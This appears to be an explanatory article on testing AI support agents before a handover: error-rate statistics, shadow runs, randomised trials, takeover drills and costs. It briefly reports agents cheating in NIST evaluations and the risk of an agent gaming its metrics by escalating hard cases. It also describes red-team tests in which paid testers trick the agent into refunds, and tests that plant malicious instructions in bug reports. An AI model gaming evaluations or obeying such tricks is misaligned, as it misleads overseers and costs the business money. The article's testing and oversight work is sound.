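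The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. An amendment postponed this requirement for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment, as National Law Review notes. The list probably excludes a refund desk but could well cover an agent that decides which customers may pay in instalments.

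The oversight duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it safely. Only remote biometric identification requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. A company could therefore let agents make other high-risk decisions without a person reviewing each one and still comply with this article, although EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on individuals. But the company would still need overseers who can step in, and a department whose staff no longer know how to do its work may not have any.

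The shop leaves decisions about discipline and credit to people for legal reasons. People also decide on product withdrawals and changes to the returns policy, because the shop doesn't yet have a good way to test an agent on them.

### Replaying past cases

The shop picks 2,000 of last year's cases at random and adds 200 rare ones, such as letters from lawyers. It scores the rare cases separately. For each case, it restores a copy of its records to how they stood when the customer wrote in. If the copy still contains the refund that staff later paid, the agent can find the answer by looking up the order.

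NIST, the US government's standards institute, has seen agents cheat in its evaluations. It suggests reading transcripts for signs of cheating, closing loopholes in the tasks and giving agents clear rules. The shop also needs imitation payment and courier services, like StrongDM's copies of Slack and Okta.

People grade the agent's decisions against the policy rather than against the staff's decisions, which were sometimes wrong. The agent tries each case three times. It reaches the goal without breaking a rule (strict success) in 93% of attempts, and does so all three times in 84% of cases. It makes no serious errors.

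Most of the agent's failures involve gift cards, so the shop leaves gift-card orders with staff and tests that arrangement on 500 new cases. It also runs a simple program on the original cases, as Chen and colleagues did in their simulated company. The program handles on-time refunds under $50 as well as the agent does, so the shop uses the program for those refunds.

### How many clean cases are enough

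A clean replay is reassuring, but 2,000 cases can't support a limit of 1 in 10,000. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n cases without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

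p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean run would have been below 5%. The 2,000 replayed cases give a bound of 1 in 667. Trying each case three times doesn't improve the bound much, because the attempts share the same facts. The shop needs about 30,000 clean cases (29,956 by the exact formula) for a bound of 1 in 10,000.

If the shop requires a run of 30,000 cases with no serious errors, an agent with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing. The shop can instead allow one error in a longer run. The upper bound is then about 4.74/n, so 47,400 cases support the same limit. The same agent would pass 92% of the time, but the trial would take 32 working days instead of 20.

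The shop must choose between these rules in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure without changing anything, even a poor agent will eventually pass. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of a clean run of 30,000, but a 23% chance of at least one such run in five tries.

### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the agent decides on live cases but its decisions have no effect. Staff answer customers as usual and don't see the agent's decisions, since they might copy them.

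Running the agent on 47,400 cases is easy, but checking its work at five minutes a case would take 3,950 hours, or about two years of one person's time. The shop therefore reviews only the 6% of cases in which the agent and the staff disagree, plus a random sample of 3,000 in which they agree.

This shortcut weakens the result, because if the agent and a worker both send money to the wrong person, nobody will look at the case unless it is in the sample. Finding no serious errors in the 3,000 sampled agreements shows only that the rate of these shared errors is below 1 in 1,000. The shop can still claim that the agent rarely makes serious errors that its staff would have avoided, which is probably the more useful comparison for a handover, but not that the agent's overall rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000.

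Reviewers find one serious error, which is within the allowance. A customer's former husband, who could still read her email, asked for a refund to a new bank account, and the agent would have paid him.

The shadow run tests decisions better than conversations, because if the agent asks a question the worker didn't, nobody knows how the customer would have answered.

### Linked errors and slow harm

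The 3/n rule counts each case as a separate test, but a support desk's cases often share a cause. Suppose 30,000 clean contacts fall into 300 groups of 100, each concerning one product under one set of rules. If the agent gets each group either all right or all wrong, the shop has effectively run only 300 separate tests.

Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between cases in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

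| Correlation within groups | Independent cases that 30,000 are worth | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | About 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | About 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even a small correlation halves the value of the evidence. The shop can estimate the correlation from minor errors, which are common enough to show whether they cluster. Generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method, can account for such clusters. In a report, NIST tested the method on results from 22 language models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

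No correction can account for a cause of failure that hasn't occurred yet. For example, problem-free cases from before the shop's couriers merged would not have predicted the trouble that followed, however many there were.

Reviewers can also miss serious errors whose harm takes time to appear. If they can recognise only a share d of serious errors when they count, the upper bound on the rate of all serious errors after n apparently clean cases rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). Suppose half of the shop's serious errors come to light only when a customer checks a bank statement months later. Then 30,000 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 1 in 5,000. If nine in ten serious errors take that long to appear, the bound is 1 in 1,000.

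Some harm shows up only across many cases. A reviewer could read each reply from a slightly unhelpful agent and find none bad enough to call an error, even while customers gradually leave.

### Assigning live cases at random

The shop now lets agents answer 20% of its customers, chosen at random, with refunds limited to $50. It assigns by customer rather than by contact, so someone who writes in twice stays in the same group. Cases that an agent escalates to staff still count as the agent's, because otherwise it could improve its results by passing on everything difficult.

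After 40 working days, the agents have handled 12,000 contacts and the staff 48,000. The shop waits another 30 days to see who comes back with the same problem. The problem stays solved in 79.4% of the agents' cases and 80.1% of the staff's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points worse than staff to 0.1 points better, so the agents are within the 2-point limit.

The more often managers check the results, the more likely somebody is to stop the trial or declare success because of a lucky week, so the shop schedules only one check, halfway through. Anyone who finds a serious error can still stop the trial immediately.

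### Four tests that ordinary benchmarks leave out

The shop can run the first three of these on the copy of its records, with AI or paid testers playing the customers.

**A policy change mid-run.** With 300 conversations open, the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 45, but only for new orders. The old policy stays on the website because it still covers older orders. Zhao and colleagues require approval to cover the exact terms of a payment, so an approval given before the change may no longer be enough. To pass, the agent must apply the right rule in all 300 conversations and keep any promise it made before the change. It gets 11 wrong, all in conversations where it had read the policy before the change. The shop makes the software reload the policy before every refund, and the agent then handles 300 new conversations without an error. By the 3/n rule, its true error rate could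 still be as high as 1%.

To test whether the agent notices a new kind of problem, the shop hides 20 different product faults among its simulated contacts and doesn't ask the agent to look for any. The agent must report at least 18, each by the tenth complaint about it, and raise no more than two false alarms. It finds 17, missing faults that customers describe in different words, such as "leaks", "drips" and "left a puddle". The shop adds a weekly job of grouping similar complaints, and the agent then finds 19 of 20 new faults. The test is small, so even finding all 20 would leave a miss rate of up to 14% plausible.

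**Customers who try to cheat.** The shop invites 30 people to talk the agent out of money and lets them keep half of what they get. The 3/n rule doesn't work here, because cheats look for weaknesses and share what works. The shop instead requires a full week in which nobody finds a trick that works twice. One tester claims that another agent promised him a refund, and gets paid in nine of 40 attempts. The shop then has the payment software check for a recorded promise, and 60 more attempts fail. It also requires a person's approval for refunds above $150 per customer per month, which limits the losses from tricks the testers missed.

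**A takeover drill.** The shop runs the drill with only the 12 people it plans to keep, because a drill with all 40 staff present would show very little. It sends the others away for the day and switches the agents off without warning. The 12 must answer the first urgent message within 15 minutes, make their first refund within an hour and settle all 75 urgent cases by the evening. They must also explain at least 16 of 20 recent decisions without the agents' help, including what would have led to a different decision.

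In the first drill, 12 practised workers take 3 hours and 10 minutes to make a refund because the finance team has cancelled their access to the payment system. This happens even though they should have time to sort the day's messages and settle about 355 cases, easily enough to cover the urgent ones. They explain only 11 of the 20 decisions, mostly because the agents haven't recorded any reasons. The shop restores the access and makes the agents log a reason for each exception. In a second drill, the first refund takes 25 minutes and the staff explain 17 decisions.

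*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with costly experiments on whether oversight works. The shop would have passed a checklist before its first drill, because its staff were trained, its procedure was written down and its off switch worked.

### Wider limits and continued sampling

The shop raises the refund limit from $50 to $150 and then to $400, and increases the agents' share of customers at the same time. It needs separate evidence for each new limit, because agents that handle $40 refunds well may not do as well with $390 ones, which attract more determined cheats.

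The shop can't collect enough evidence on the largest refunds in a practical amount of time. Only 0.5% of contacts, or seven or eight a day, involve more than $400, so collecting 30,000 of them would take 16 years. After a year without errors, the upper bound on the error rate would still be 1 in 625, so the shop keeps human approval for these refunds. With so few to approve, a reviewer has time to check each one properly.

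The software also has to enforce the limits. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's October 2026 advice to give agents minimal access that a company can withdraw, involve people as the stakes rise, and keep records that agents can't alter. The shop follows this advice by giving the agents a payment account that can't send more than $400.

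At the end of the procedure, the agents handle 96% of customers. The other 4%, about 60 a day, are chosen at random and go to the 12 remaining staff. This keeps the staff in practice and gives the shop a permanent comparison group, which it needs to detect harm that takes months to appear.

Staff also read 100 random agent conversations a day, which takes about eight staff hours in total. If they find a second serious error within a quarter, the shop goes back to the previous limit. An agent with an error rate exactly at the 1-in-10,000 limit would trigger that rule in about one quarter in eight. Earlier test results no longer count if the shop replaces the model behind the agent, so it repeats the replay and a shadow run before it switches.

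Serious errors are rare, so near misses can give an earlier warning. Guidance from NIST and two other US agencies, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, defines a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. For the shop, that includes every payment the software blocked. If blocked payments rise from three a week to 30, something has changed, even though no customer has lost money.

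### Total cost with and without agents

A department's wage bill is easy to compare before and after a handover, but it leaves out much of what the agents cost.

| Cost per year | Staff only | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff | $2,000,000 for 40 people | $600,000 for 12 people, who take escalated cases, review samples and stand by |
| Supervisors | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Agents' software and model use, at $1 a contact | | $360,000 |
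| Keeping documents, permissions and tests up to date | | $240,000 |
| Mistakes, including lost customers | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $2,250,000 | $1,550,000 |

The shop saves $700,000 a year. If it counted only wages, it would claim twice that.

The cost of mistakes is the least certain number. The saving would disappear if the agents drove away one extra customer worth $500 in every 257 contacts, an increase of 0.39 percentage points. If 5% of customers normally stop buying after a contact, the randomised trial could measure a difference in that rate only to within about 0.44 points, so it could easily have missed a loss large enough to cancel the saving. Comparing customers served by the agents with the 4% who still reach staff for a year would narrow the margin to about 0.36 points, which is only just enough. Until then, it would be unwise for the shop to treat the $700,000 as certain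 or sign a long contract based on it.

### What changes for an engineering department

An engineering department has far fewer cases, and each one can affect every customer. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI made about 1,500 changes in five months. Even if none had caused a serious fault, the 3/n bound on the rate of serious faults would be 1 in 500. A team that merged 20 changes a day would need six years to reach 30,000 changes.

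A software team can run thousands of automated tests an hour on each change, but the tests share the same code and often the same assumptions, so they can all miss the same mistake. If the team has misunderstood a requirement, running more tests based on that misunderstanding adds almost no evidence that the change is right. Engineers therefore have to rely more on limiting the damage from a bad change than on proving that bad changes are rare. For example, they can release a change to 1% of users and have the software restore the old version automatically if errors rise.

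The steps themselves stay much the same:

- The list of decision rights covers merging code, releasing it, deleting data, granting access and choosing what to build. An agent can merge code for months before anyone needs to let it delete a live database.
- For a replay, the agent gets the program as it was before an old fault was fixed, with hidden tests. The company must remove the later history, or the agent may find the fix there.
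- In a shadow run, agents write their own version of each change and nobody merges it. Two very different programs can both be right, so reviewers compare what the programs do, which takes longer than comparing two refunds.
- A randomised trial assigns tasks to agents or engineers and counts faults over the following months. It should also record how long the next change to the same code takes, because poor structure shows up there first.
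- The special tests might change a data-retention rule halfway through a project, alter how an outside service behaves, and hide malicious instructions in a bug report.
- In the takeover drill, engineers get a copy of the system with a planted fault and no agents. They have to restore the service within an hour, repair the fault within a day and explain ten recent changes.

The engineering drill should have a stricter pass mark than the shop drill, because a company may not survive a week in which nobody can repair its product, whereas customers can usually wait a day for a refund.

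### How published guidance compares

Much of the official guidance on evaluating AI covers single steps of this procedure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft is partly for companies that deploy AI and would help the shop with its replay, but NIST acknowledges that automated benchmark evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies, published a similar document in July, also limited to automated evaluations.

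The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026) urges NIST to consider Princeton researchers' findings on agents' reliability. The shop's three attempts per case address part of the reliability problem.

MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops benchmarks, comes closer to a staged test. At its lowest level, a system "may be capable" of a task. At the second, it can do the task in usual circumstances, and at the third, it also stays within its boundaries. This order is sensible, and the shop's replay tests roughly the same things. But a system could pass these three levels without anyone knowing whether the shop's staff could take over from it.

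Guidance on what to do after a handover is thinner. A NIST (2026) report on monitoring AI in use, based on three workshops and a literature review, found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. NIST's newest draft may help with comparing staff who have AI with staff who don't. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened it for comment on 24 November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now have to use for AI.)

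The incident guidance from NIST and its partner agencies recommends the most preparation. It recommends running drills and starting a deployment only once the organisation's leaders are satisfied with a structured risk assessment. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though deployers can use it too. The pass marks in the shop's procedure don't come from any of these documents, and another company should set its own based on how serious its errors would be.

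### When the test costs more than it saves

A manager could object that all this costs more than it saves. Suppose the shop's test takes nine months and costs $225,000, mostly for copying its systems and paying reviewers. The shop also gives up as much as $525,000 in savings while it waits, which brings the total cost to as much as $750,000, more than the agents save in a year.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how likely an untested handover is to fail. If a failure would cost $3 million in lost customers, refunds and rehiring, and a $750,000 test would reliably prevent it, the test pays for itself when the chance of failure is above 25%. The surveys of employers don't show how often handovers fail, so a manager could reasonably put the chance at 10%.

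However, most of the test's cost comes from delayed savings, and the shop can avoid some of that delay. To answer questions such as "where is my parcel?", an agent only needs to read records, not change them. The shop could hand these questions over straight after the replay, with sampling, while it tests refunds. If doing so brings in 40% of the savings from the third month onward, the cost of the test falls to about $590,000 and the break-even chance of failure to about 20%. The shop can also reuse the copied systems and test cases each time it changes models.

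The shop can reduce the amount of testing further by making errors less serious. For example, a 48-hour hold on refunds to new bank accounts would let staff stop many payments to the wrong person. If the shop could then accept an error rate of up to 1 in 1,000, it would need 3,000 test cases without an error. That is two days of customer contacts, but the shop should spread the cases over several weeks to catch different kinds of problem.

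The objection is right for a small department. A shop that pays four support workers a total of $200,000 a year would need more than two years to recover the cost of a $225,000 test, even if agents saved half of those wages. It would do better to replay 300 old cases, let an agent answer routine questions and have its staff approve the refunds.
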